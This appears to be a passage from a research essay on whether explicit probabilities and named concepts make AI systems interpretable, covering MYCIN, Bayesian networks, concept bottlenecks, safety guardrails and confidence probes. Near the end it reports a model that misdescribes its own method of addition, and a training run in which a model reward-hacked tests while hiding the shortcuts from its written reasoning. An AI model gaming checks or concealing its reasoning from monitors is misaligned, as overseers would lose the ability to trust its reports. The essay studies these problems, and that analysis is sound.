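The best-documented test of readable numbers is MYCIN, a program that Stanford University researchers developed in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. It eventually had about 500 rules. *Details of the Consultation System* gives one of them in English: if an unidentified organism is rod-shaped, gram-negative (a result of a staining test) and aerobic, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria.

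Anyone can read that rule, but the 0.8 is easy to misunderstand. It is a *certainty factor*, which runs from −1 to +1, and under MYCIN's original definition a positive factor is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. A factor of 0.8 would raise the probability of a diagnosis from 0.01 to about 0.80, or from 0.5 to 0.90. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter by members of the project, notes that people confused certainty factors with probabilities because the two are nearly equal when the starting probability is small.

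In practice the factors meant several things at once. A factor of 0.2 could mean that the evidence made a conclusion slightly more likely, or that the person who wrote the rule was only slightly confident in it. Many factors also reflected how harmful a mistake would be. MYCIN's rules gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* in burned patients because this organism often causes fatal infections and resists most common antibiotics. Someone who read that factor as a forecast would overestimate how common the organism was. The number was visible, but nobody could tell from it how much reflected probability and how much reflected the harm of a mistake.

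*Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) showed that the definition of MYCIN's certainty factors was inconsistent with the way the program combined them. The program combined two positive factors x and y into x + y(1 − x). Suppose an expert thinks that fever, headache or a rash would each suggest a disease with a factor of 0.4, and a patient has all three. If the expert writes one rule that joins the symptoms with "or", the result is 0.4. If she writes three separate rules, it is 0.78, although a reader would think that the two versions mean the same thing.

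But explicit arithmetic also helped the team find and correct a fault, which is the kind of repair that advocates of explicit numbers have in mind. MYCIN originally added up the evidence for and against a diagnosis separately, then subtracted the second total from the first. Eight or nine supporting rules might bring a diagnosis to 0.999, and a single opposing rule with a factor of 0.8 would then cut it to 0.199. Since MYCIN disregarded anything at or below 0.2, one piece of evidence could cancel all the rest. In about 1977 the team changed the formula, and the same evidence then gave more than 0.99.

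### Coarser numbers, same treatment

In 1979 Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how much the exact values of MYCIN's factors mattered. They took ten meningitis cases from an earlier evaluation and rounded the factors in all the rules to coarser and coarser scales. The original scale had 1,000 intervals between 0 and 1. The coarsest had two, so every positive factor became 0, 0.5 or 1.

| Intervals between 0 and 1 | Cases with the same list of organisms | Cases with the same treatment |
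|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 5 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 4 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 3 | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 2 | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The treatments hardly changed until the scale was extremely coarse. The mildest versions of the test were not very demanding, though. Apart from rules whose conclusions were certain, the most common factors were 0.8 and 0.2. A scale with five intervals includes both, so it left many rules unchanged. With two intervals, 0.8 became 1 and 0.2 became 0, so strong evidence was treated as certain and weak evidence was ignored.

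*Uncertainty and Evidential Support* attributes the result partly to MYCIN's short chains of inference and to the fact that a single rule often settled a conclusion, which left errors little chance to build up. One drug also works against many organisms. UT Austin's *Sensitivity Analysis* adds that MYCIN, as a precaution, treated every organism with a certainty factor above 0.2, so a patient would get the same drug even if an organism's factor fell from 0.8 to 0.6.

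So a doctor who corrected one of MYCIN's factors would often have made no difference to the patient. She would have learned more about MYCIN's behaviour from the rules, the 0.2 cut-off and the list of drugs. But she could not always have understood the rules by reading them one at a time. In 1976 a colleague of Clancey's was writing rules with factors as low as 0.05, which could pass the cut-off only in combination. Clancey complained by email that he did not understand how a rule could stand on its own without expressing a significant truth. He suspected that these rules were fragments of larger ones that nobody had written down.

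### Noise in a diagnostic network

The numbers in a *Bayesian network* are ordinary probabilities, so it avoids MYCIN's confusion about what the numbers mean. The network has nodes, such as diseases and symptoms, and links that show which nodes directly influence others. In the 1990s researchers asked the same question about these networks that Clancey had asked about MYCIN. *The sensitivity of belief networks to imprecise probabilities* (Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues, 1996) reports experiments on networks for diagnosing liver and bile disease. *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?* (Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues, 1996) tries to explain the results.

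The researchers used three networks with 42, 146 and 245 nodes, which covered two, three and four diseases. Each network had three kinds of number: how common each disease was, how likely it was to cause each symptom, and how likely the symptom was to appear without the disease. They added random noise to one kind at a time, in 273 versions of the networks, and ran 291,200 tests in total.

The noise was severe even at the lowest level, where a typical error multiplied or divided the odds by ten. A probability of 0.8 (odds of 4 to 1) might become 0.98 (40 to 1) or 0.29 (0.4 to 1). At the higher levels, a typical error changed the odds by a factor of 100 or 1,000. Yet the average probability that the networks gave to the correct diagnosis fell only modestly. Noise in the links between diseases and symptoms caused the largest drop.

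A diagnosis can remain likely despite such errors. Suppose 1% of patients have a disease. The disease causes each of three independent symptoms with a probability of 0.8, and each symptom has a 0.05 probability of appearing for some other reason. A patient with all three symptoms has a 0.98 probability of having the disease. If an expert wrongly uses 0.5 instead of 0.8 for all three symptoms, the calculated probability is still 0.92. If she gets the numbers right but leaves out the link between the disease and one symptom, it drops to 0.73.

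Henrion and colleagues conclude that it is much more important to get the diseases, symptoms and relationships right than to quantify them precisely. They have better evidence that precise numbers matter little than that the rest matters a lot. They generated the test patients from the same body of medical knowledge as the networks, so the networks' links were already mostly right. When Pradhan and colleagues included patients with diseases that were missing from the networks, performance also fell only modestly. Reducing each disease from four levels of severity to "present" or "absent" had no significant effect.

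The score that Henrion and colleagues used for the networks also hides some errors. Suppose that 70% of patients with certain symptoms have a disease. One program gives all of them a probability of 0.7. Another gives a random half of them 1 and the rest 0.4. Both programs assign the correct answer an average probability of 0.58, so they get the same score. But the second program treats the disease as certain in half the patients, and 30% of those patients don't have it. Henrion and colleagues acknowledge that their score can reward a noisy network for disagreeing with an accurate one. They also warn that networks for prediction may be more sensitive to noise than networks for diagnosis.

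These results are reassuring for someone who builds a diagnostic network from experts' rough guesses. But they also suggest that reading the network's probabilities is a limited way to understand it, since many different sets of numbers would lead to the same diagnosis. The links between nodes explain more, though a person can understand them only if the nodes are named accurately.

### Labels that promise too much

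In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott accused his colleagues of fooling themselves with the names they gave parts of their programs. Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes his complaint that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is "merely begging the question" until he proves otherwise. McDermott's advice was to call the loop "G0034" and see whether anyone would still believe that it implements some part of understanding, a 
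passage *wishful mnemonics* (2023) also quotes.

The same renaming test works for stored knowledge. *Truly Part of You* repeats McDermott's example of a program that records that happiness is a state of mind. If "STATE-OF-MIND" is renamed "G1073", the program records only that happiness is a G1073, which is much less impressive. Any meaning lost in the renaming came from the reader, as it does when "x17" replaces "raven" in NARS.

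John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that the central problem of interpretability is connecting the parts of a model to things in the world, and that writing the model as a network of probabilities doesn't solve it. A standard textbook network links the season to rain and sprinkler use, both of these to wet pavement, and wet pavement to slipperiness. The mathematics would be the same if the nodes stood for the causes of a bad night's sleep, so the network is less clear than it looks.

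A system can follow an explicit rule and always give the right answer while still mislabeling its inputs. Suppose a neural network labels each of two birds as black or white, and the system then applies a written rule that the birds match if their labels are the same. Developers train the whole system by telling it only whether each pair matches. If the network swaps the two labels, the system still gets every pair right. The rule is correct and readable, but anyone who relied on the label "black" for another purpose would be wrong every time. Belle and Marcus mention evidence that networks in neurosymbolic systems do learn properties their designers did not intend.

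In practice, labels should be tested by how the system behaves, much as Rosa asks whether a stored 0.9 functions as a measure of uncertainty. In the matching system, showing the network a single raven would reveal the problem. Such testing is easy with two labels but much harder with millions.

### Millions of nodes without names

People wrote MYCIN's rules by hand, so every term in them had a name. A system that learns its own probabilistic model of the world would have to create most of its nodes, and these would have no names. AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepts that such a model might match a neural network's performance with fewer parts. But he expects that a model with general intelligence would still need millions, billions or trillions of them, and that people could not interpret it without a revolutionary advance in methods.

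Some researchers in *probabilistic programming* are more optimistic. Staton (2025) defines this as writing statistical models as programs, and his examples include models of Covid-19 and of collisions in the Large Hadron Collider. A learning system can also write such programs, using building blocks that people have chosen. In one example, the blocks for describing a series of measurements include a steady trend, a repeating cycle and a sudden change. If the learned program contains the cycle block, a person can see that it models the measurements as repeating, whatever its variables are called.

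The optimists therefore distinguish a program's structure from its names. A reader can learn something from a good structure even if the names are useless, and a language model might be able to suggest better names afterwards. They also point out that people already understand and use very large models that no single person could hold in mind, such as epidemic simulators and video game physics engines.

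Byrnes agrees that learned programs would probably be easier to interpret than neural networks, but he doubts that people could understand a very large one. He can believe that people could follow the structure of a program that recognises handwritten characters. A model of the whole world would have to include the colour of tyres, the rules of etiquette and mathematicians' tricks, and he guesses that it might be a billion times more complicated. He asks how anyone would find English names for a great physicist's intuitions. The simulators do not resolve this doubt, because people designed them piece by piece and knew what each piece was for.

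How easy a system is to understand also depends on the method it uses, as well as its size and the names of its parts. A computer can do arithmetic on a clock face by subtracting 12 whenever the total passes 12, or by converting each number into waves, combining the waves and converting the result back. The second method, which resembles the way some language models add, would be harder to follow even in a short program with helpful names. So if probabilistic programs encourage a system to learn the first kind of method, they could make it clearer without making it small. Whether they do that for complicated subjects is an open question, and the answer could depend on the subject, since the joints of a chair have a natural description in words but the texture of its fabric may not.

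In *Toward Universal and Interpretable World Models for Open-Ended Learning Agents*, Da Costa proposes a class of Bayesian networks with few links, which an agent could extend as it explores, and claims that they may be both interpretable and practical on a large scale. A June 2026 abstract from Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII, 2026) describes probabilistic programming platforms that need about a twentieth as much code as experts would write by hand and run at least as fast. Shorter programs are easier to check. But the abstract says only that it "may be possible" to scale the approach into AI that is more controllable than large neural models, so it does not yet answer Byrnes.

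### Networks that must decide through named scores

Another approach, the *concept bottleneck model*, keeps the neural network but makes it base its decisions on concepts that people have named in advance. Pang Wei Koh and his colleagues studied these models in 2020. One part of the model takes a picture and gives each concept a score, and the other part makes the decision from those scores alone. For knee X-rays, the model scored concepts such as bone spurs to determine how severe the patient's arthritis was. For photographs of birds, it identified the species from concepts such as wing colour.

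The models were about as accurate as ordinary networks on these tasks. People could also correct them. If a model missed a bone spur, a doctor could fix the score and the model's prediction would change. Koh and his colleagues found that such corrections improved the results. This seems to give a neural network the main advantages of written-out numbers.

But a score can carry information that isn't part of the concept it is named after. Suppose the first part of a model scores birds on a single concept, "black", and the second part uses that score to tell ravens from crows. Both birds are black, so a score that measured only blackness wouldn't help. During training, however, the first part could learn to give ravens 0.97 and crows 0.93, and the second part could learn to answer "raven" for anything above 0.95. Both scores are reasonable for a black bird. A user would conclude that the model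 recognises ravens by their colour, when it actually recognises them by something else, such as the shape of the beak, and encodes the answer in the second decimal place.

Researchers call this *leakage*. It also makes correcting the scores unreliable. If a user notices that a crow is completely black and changes its score from 0.93 to 1, the model will classify it as a raven. In 2021 Anita Mahinpei and her colleagues demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits. They gave a model two concepts, whether a digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, and found that the scores could help predict whether other digits were odd or even, although knowing that a digit is neither 4 nor 5 doesn't reveal this.

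The simplest remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1. The raven and the crow then both get 1, so nothing leaks, but the model can no longer tell them apart. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), Marton Havasi, Sonali Parbhoo and Finale Doshi-Velez also used yes-or-no concepts, but their model accounts for how the concepts depend on each other and can include a separate channel for information that the named concepts leave out. This can restore accuracy without hiding the extra information in the scores. But the information in the extra channel is unlabelled, so a model that relies heavily on it is opaque again.

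More recent work tries to measure or prevent leakage. In 2025, Enrico Parisini and his colleagues proposed one measure for information about the decision that leaks into the scores and a second for information about one concept that leaks into another concept's score. They reported that these measures predict how a model will respond when people correct its scores. The same year, Antonio Almudévar and his colleagues argued in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that training a score to predict a concept doesn't stop it from containing other information. Their version of the model penalises any information in a score beyond its concept. Kalburge and Lengyel impose a similar requirement when they ask whether a network holds only a posterior or also the inputs it came from.

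None of these remedies supplies a missing concept. If beak shape separates ravens from crows, somebody has to think of including it. Guide Labs builds models that have to explain their outputs through concepts people can understand, and says that this need not make them perform worse. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that one of the company's language models also learned thousands of concepts that nobody explicitly trained it to learn, including British spelling, typing errors and the word "you" in six languages. This eases the shortage of concepts, but people have to name the new ones afterwards, so McDermott's warning applies to each of them.

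### A limit on the probability of harm

The most ambitious use of explicit probabilities is to keep powerful AI systems safe. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed *Scientist AI*, a system that would have no goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain what the system has observed, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system would treat a sentence in its data as something a person wrote, not as a fact. It would also act as a *guardrail* for other AI systems by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if the probability was too high.

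Suppose an AI that runs a chemical plant proposes to raise the pressure in a tank, and the guardrail blocks anything with more than a 0.01 probability of an explosion. The evidence leaves three theories about the tank:

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Probability of an explosion if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| The tank is sound | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| A valve is worn | 0.09 | 0.005 |
| A weld is cracked | 0.01 | 0.5 |

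Weighting each risk by the probability of its theory gives an overall risk of 0.006, so the guardrail would allow the action. But if the weld is cracked, the tank has an even chance of exploding. Bengio, Michael Cohen and their colleagues therefore looked for bounds based on cautious but plausible theories in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). A simple version would consider every theory with a probability of at least 0.005 and use the most dangerous one. That would block the action until somebody had inspected the weld. If the inspector found no crack, the worst remaining risk would be 0.005 and the action could go ahead.

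The cut-off of 0.005 follows from a limit on how far the true theory's probability is likely to fall. If that probability starts at 0.1 or more, and the system updates it correctly by Bayes' rule, there is at most a 5% chance that it will ever drop below a twentieth of its starting value, however much evidence comes in. A twentieth of 0.1 is 0.005, so with a probability of at least 95%, the guardrail will always consider the true theory, and the risk it calculates will never be lower than the true risk.

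That guarantee depends on several assumptions, including that the true theory is on the list. If the danger comes from a corroded bolt and no theory includes bolts, the calculation offers no protection. A 5% chance of missing the truth is also far too high when the outcome could be a catastrophe. Reducing it to one in a million would lower the cut-off to 0.0000001, and so many far-fetched theories might then qualify that the guardrail would block nearly everything.

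The updating has to be accurate as well. Nobody can apply Bayes' rule exactly to a realistic problem, so Bengio and his colleagues want to train a large neural network to approximate it. The network's output probabilities would be explicit, but the calculation behind them would be as hard to inspect as in any other network. Errors that hardly affect a diagnosis can also matter a great deal to a safety limit. Suppose the limit is 1 in 50,000 and an action's true risk is 1 in 10,000, five times the limit. With the lowest noise that Henrion and colleagues used, the guardrail would let the action through about a quarter of the time.

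Limiting the risk of each action doesn't limit the total risk. If a system takes 100,000 independent actions and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. The guardrail would have to keep a running total of the risk or assess the risk of whole plans.

McDermott's objection is perhaps the most serious. The guardrail needs a variable for harm, and it can block only what that variable measures. If the variable actually tracks *reports* of harm, a plan that injures people and prevents anyone from finding out will get a low probability. The probability and the limit would both be visible, but they would apply to reports of harm rather than to harm itself.

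### Proofs about a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Bengio, sets out a broader programme, *guaranteed safe AI*, that aims for proofs. It combines a mathematical model of how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification according to the model. The proof may concern a probability, for example that the chance of an explosion is below one in a million.

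With this approach, the AI can be a neural network that nobody can interpret, because an ordinary program can check the proof. People have to be able to read and trust the model of the world and the specification instead. This is sensible in a narrow field, where engineers can write down what counts as, for example, a safe pressure in a tank, and know a good deal about how tanks fail. Loosemore thought that nobody could guarantee the behaviour of a mind built from weak constraints, but he might accept this arrangement, since the guarantee covers the actions that the plant permits and not the mind that proposes them.

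Critics doubt that formal verification can extend much further. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, and that nobody has models of the physical world detailed enough to make proofs about the most worrying threats meaningful. To prove that a new molecule is harmless, for instance, someone would need accurate data about the human bodies in question and a model that predicts the molecule's effects on them, and a proof based on a bad model would still pass every check.

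Supporters can reply that a model does not have to be exact if its errors are on the side of caution. An engineer who doesn't know how strong a weld is can assume the lowest strength the evidence allows. This works when she knows which direction is cautious. In medicine or politics, withholding an action can be as harmful as taking it, so no single assumption is safe. The reply is therefore convincing for tanks and power grids, but much less so for a general-purpose assistant.

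Developers have built parts of these designs, on very different scales. Experiments in the 2024 paper by Bengio and Cohen used a simulated slot machine that could explode, a problem small enough for the researchers to calculate the right probabilities. In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit, to develop Scientist AI. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme that funds tools for writing the models and specifications that proofs would need, along with trials in particular industries.

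*Research Agenda* makes a related proposal to build a powerful, easily interpretable model of the world, separate from any agent, instead of building a safe agent. People could then look up what they need to know, including how to make other AI systems safe. This would require a way to learn an enormous model and keep it readable, and Byrnes doubts anyone knows how to do that.

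## Whether numbers can be read out of a trained network

If nobody knows how to build an enormous model of the world that stays readable, people will have to find out what an unreadable one contains. Researchers have already recovered integers, beliefs about hidden states and chances of success from networks whose numbers nobody labelled, so these networks aren't completely opaque. Confidence is a useful further test because it can also appear in a language model's output. When a model outputs "95% sure", researchers can check whether anything inside it corresponds to that number.

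### Training a probe for confidence

A researcher can train a probe for confidence the same way as a probe for truth, using a model's right and wrong answers to trivia questions instead of true and false sentences. She then tests it on questions she held back, pairing each right answer with a wrong one and counting how often the right one scores higher, which would happen half the time by chance. She also checks the probe's calibration.

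In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on a model's activity after it had read a question but before it had written anything. In models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the probes predicted success better than the models' stated predictions did.

This shows that the activity contains information about which answers will be right, but not that the model has estimated its own chances. The probe might just be detecting questions about obscure people, which most models get wrong. It therefore has to predict correctness better than features that can be measured without the model's activity, such as the topic of the question or the length of the answer.

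A network's internal activity often adds only a little to predictions of whether its answers are correct. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), it improved these predictions by about three percentage points at most, and made them slightly worse for obscure questions. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found that a detector using both a model's outputs and its activity ranked between 0.2 and 6 percentage points more pairs of responses correctly than one using outputs alone. The smallest gains came on a task where the outputs were already nearly sufficient. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that activity early in a model's reasoning added little once the researcher accounted for the question's difficulty. But it still helped to tell right from wrong answers to the same question, which difficulty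 cannot explain.

There is good reason to expect modest results, because whether an answer is correct depends on the world as well as on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* points out that refusing to answer is the model's own decision, so something inside the model must encode it. But a model that learned a false date from its training text may have no internal sign of the error. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), the probe failed to detect wrong answers that a model gave consistently.

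A probe can also recover facts that a model fails to state. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that a linear model trained on a language model's activity, with only a few dozen labelled examples, often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language model's written answers. The labels could have supplied some of the knowledge, but probes trained only on other statistics, with no labels for the one being estimated, were also more accurate than the written answers.

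### New kinds of question

A probe that works on trivia may fail elsewhere, so the researcher next tests it on questions unlike those it was trained on. Negation is a simple test. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on plain statements such as "ravens are black". From the fourth layer onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on plain statements. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 were almost always wrong. This would happen if they detected whether "raven" and "black" belong together and ignored the "not". Probes from the middle layers handled negation much better.

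Other probes fail to distinguish truth from obedience. A model that answers truthfully is usually also doing what the user asked, so a probe can learn to detect either one. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) separated the two by having models play characters who deny facts, and several earlier probes did worse than chance on this test. A new probe, trained on examples in which truth and obedience were unrelated, ranked at least 90% of pairs correctly in all three models.

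A probe can also keep its ranking but lose its calibration. Suppose it scores one group of maths problems at 0.9 and another at 0.7, and the model solves 60% of the first and 30% of the second. The order is right, but anyone who relied on the scores would trust the model far too much. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* reports this kind of failure in a probe trained on factual questions and applied to mathematics.

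A good probe can fail on new questions if the model has different signals for different tasks. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) found in *Correctness Is a Direction* that the directions for correct answers on science questions, school biology and a test of common misconceptions were nearly unrelated. A probe that is accurate for one of these could therefore be useless for another.

### Changing the activity

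A probe that passes all these tests might still read information the model doesn't use. To find out, researchers change the model's internal activity and see whether its behavior changes, a method called *steering*.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested the model Gemma 3 27B on questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. They averaged its activity separately over 25 high-confidence cases and 25 low-confidence cases, and took the difference between the two averages. They then added this difference to the model's activity on new questions, or subtracted it, changing the activity by at most 6% of its usual size.

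Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of questions. It abstained on 66.5% when steered most strongly towards low confidence, and on 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence. Steering did not give the model any more knowledge. Out of 1,000 questions, the figures imply about 198 right answers and 137 wrong ones with the strongest low-confidence steering, and 499 right and 431 wrong with the strongest high-confidence steering.

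This is good evidence that the direction affects whether the model answers, but weaker evidence that it represents confidence. Kumaran and colleagues chose their cases by how much more probable the model's best answer was than the option to abstain. The direction therefore partly measures the model's tendency to abstain, so it is less surprising that adding or subtracting it changed how often the model abstained.

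Steering can also fail where a probe succeeds. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) found information about correctness in all six of the code-writing models it tested, but pushing their activity towards "correct" did not reliably improve their programs. This would be expected if the probes detect signs of a bug, because removing those signs from the model's activity would not fix the bug.

### Features that nobody named beforehand

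A researcher who trains a probe has to know what she is looking for, but a *sparse autoencoder* can suggest quantities she hasn't thought of. It is a small network that rebuilds another network's activity from a list of thousands of features, using as few as possible. Each feature is a direction in the activity that the autoencoder learns during training.

For example, suppose the activity consists of two numbers and the list has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activity (3, 4) could be three units of the first feature plus four of the second, or five units of the third alone. The autoencoder tends to use the third alone, because that takes only one feature. The researcher then reads the texts on which this feature is most active. If they are all about painted birds, she names it "painted bird", and she can add its direction to the model's activity to see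 whether the model starts writing about painted birds.

The model may have combined separate features for "painted" and "bird". In that case, the autoencoder would have rebuilt the activity perfectly from features the model did not use.

Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for this problem in artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four leading designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features. On real language models, they compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they had restricted either the directions or the pattern of activation to random values:

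| Test | Ordinary autoencoders | Partly random versions |
|---|---|---|
| How easily the features can be interpreted | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well a few features predict a known property | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| How well changing features changes behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

If a partly random list does nearly as well, a high score on these tests is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the features the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the field needs better tests, but they don't conclude that the features are never real. A name such as "painted bird" needs the same checking as the labels in a concept bottleneck model.

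### Three readings of one model's confidence

A researcher can get at least three numbers for a model's confidence in an answer: the probability the model assigned to that answer, the output of a probe applied to its internal activations, and the percentage it states when asked.

The answer probability usually needs correcting. Suppose a model gives four possible answers scores of 8, 4, 2 and 0. Softmax turns these into a probability of 0.98 for the first answer, which may be far too high. Researchers correct this by dividing the scores by a constant that makes the probabilities match the model's accuracy on other questions. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues found that the best constant for GPT-4o was 4.1, which would lower the 0.98 to 0.57. The calibrated probability therefore depends on someone having marked the model's answers, as well as on the model's scores.

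The readings often disagree. In the four models that Kumaran and colleagues tested, the correlation between the corrected answer probabilities and the stated confidence was only about 0.3 to 0.4, where 1 is perfect agreement. Each helped to predict when a model would abstain, even when the other was taken into account. In Gemma 3 27B, probes of the activity just before the answer accounted for 58% of the variation in the answer probabilities and 39% of the variation in the stated confidence. The researchers infer that both are incomplete readings of a richer internal state. But a probe for correctness ranked only 59% of pairs correctly, so this state did not contain much more information about whether an answer was right.

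Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, also compared the readings in newer models. The first and last rows of this table cover four models that answered two sets of questions without written reasoning. The probe's score is for one of these models, Gemma 4 31B, on one set.

| Reading | Pairs in which the right answer scored higher |
|---|---|
| Corrected answer probability | 62 to 80% |
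| Probe just after the answer | 66% |
| Number stated by the model | 51 to 68% |

The answer probability is less useful for models that reason in writing before answering. The reasoning usually determines the final answer, so the probability is close to 1 whether or not the reasoning is sound. In four of seven comparisons using these models, stated confidence predicted correctness better than the answer probability did.

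Small models' stated percentages can be nearly useless. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* partly remedies this by training a model on its own answers, with the percentages replaced by a probe's scores. After training, the model stated better-calibrated percentages.

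Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared the internal directions for accuracy and stated confidence in three small models. In their detailed example, probes could predict both quantities, but the two directions were almost at right angles. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has information about its likely accuracy that it does not use when it states a percentage.

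The angle alone does not prove this. If two numbers in a model's activity always rise and fall together, a probe that reads only the first and a probe that reads only the second can give identical scores, even though their directions are at right angles. Miao and Ungar's steering is better evidence, since it changed the stated percentage directly. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering along a direction they found using maths problems moved the average stated confidence on trivia from 24% to as low as 6% or as high as 77%. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same method moved the average only between 53% and 64%. They then used a probe's estimate of accuracy to decide how far to steer each answer, which reduced the calibration error by a factor of four to seven.

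### How a model produces the percentage

A model might work out its confidence only when asked, or it might work it out while answering and retrieve the result later. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested these possibilities, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. The model processed a question, an answer, a line break and then a request to rate the answer. Activity at the line break cannot depend on the request, because a language model's activity at each position depends only on the text up to that point.

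Steering the activity at the line break nevertheless changed the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the last position before the rating worked best in layers 30 to 35. The researchers also replaced the line-break activity for a highly rated answer with activity from a low-rated answer to a different question. The rating fell, even though the question and answer had not changed. Swaps between two highly rated answers did not have this effect.

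They also blocked routes that carry information through the model. When the last position could not read the question and answer directly, about 10% of ratings changed, no more than in a control. In a version with a short request, about 21% changed when the last position could not read the line break. The model therefore seems to evaluate the answer at the line break, store the result there, and retrieve it when writing the rating. Other routes must contribute, since restoring the line-break activity in a damaged run brought back only part of the original confidence.

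The rating reflects more than how probable the answer's words were. Six measures of those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activity at the line break explained 38%. Something close to a rating is present before anybody asks for one, which complicates the view that no number exists until the request. But the model calculates this temporary pattern for one answer, whereas NARS keeps the 0.9 beside a statement.

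It is less clear what the pattern measures. Kumaran asked eight models for answers and confidence ratings, and later had them choose whether to show each answer to a user or withhold it. Stated confidence predicted this choice considerably better than it predicted whether the answer was right. In Gemma 4, a probe applied just after the answer predicted the later choice for 94% of pairs, although the model had not yet been told about the choice.

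Part of this gap could arise even if the rating were an honest estimate of correctness. If a model withholds every answer that it rates below 75%, its ratings predict its choices perfectly, but some of the answers it rates at 90% will still be wrong. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the rating that the answer probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted the choice, but predicted correctness no better than chance. This test depends on the answer probabilities capturing most of the model's evidence, which is less plausible for models that reason in writing. For models that don't, "95%" seems to describe how firmly the model will stand by its answer more than how likely the answer is to be right.

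### Sums by one method, explained by another

Models also give misleading accounts of their methods. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built a more readable substitute for parts of the model, using features similar to those of a sparse autoencoder, and traced which ones influenced the answer.

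Two paths ran in parallel. One estimated that the sum was in the low nineties. The other calculated the exact last digit, which must be 5 when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and adding the tens.

The explanation describes a correct method that people use to add, so nobody could have told from reading it that the model adds differently. The model probably learned to explain sums from people's explanations, and separately learned to do them because its training rewarded correct predictions. People have a similar problem when they justify a choice whose causes they did not observe. This example covers one sum in one model, so it does not show how often such explanations are wrong.

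### What written reasoning reveals

Reasoning that a model writes before it answers is better evidence than an explanation it gives afterwards. The model's later words depend on its earlier ones, so a long calculation may have to pass through the text. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, found that monitors with access to a model's reasoning detected misbehaviour better than those given only its actions. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor.

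Developers can make this evidence less reliable by penalizing what it reveals. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts affected the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way to score well without doing the task properly, such as making a program pass its tests without fixing it. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

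Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) adds that words associated with shortcuts fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. If those signs are a fair guide, the model took about 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number it did not mention rose from 11 to 46. A monitor that only counted admissions would have recorded an improvement. In a similar run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed about as frequent. Google used a small run that was not part of any released model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere, but the comparison makes the penalty the likely cause of the drop in mentions.

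Models may also come to need less written reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, found that models got better at reasoning without writing anything down as they got better at predicting text in pretraining, and with some changes to their design. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover gives more evidence of the relationship between text prediction and unwritten reasoning, and asks every leading company to publish its figures. If the relationship holds, developers will make written reasoning less informative just by improving their models in the usual way.

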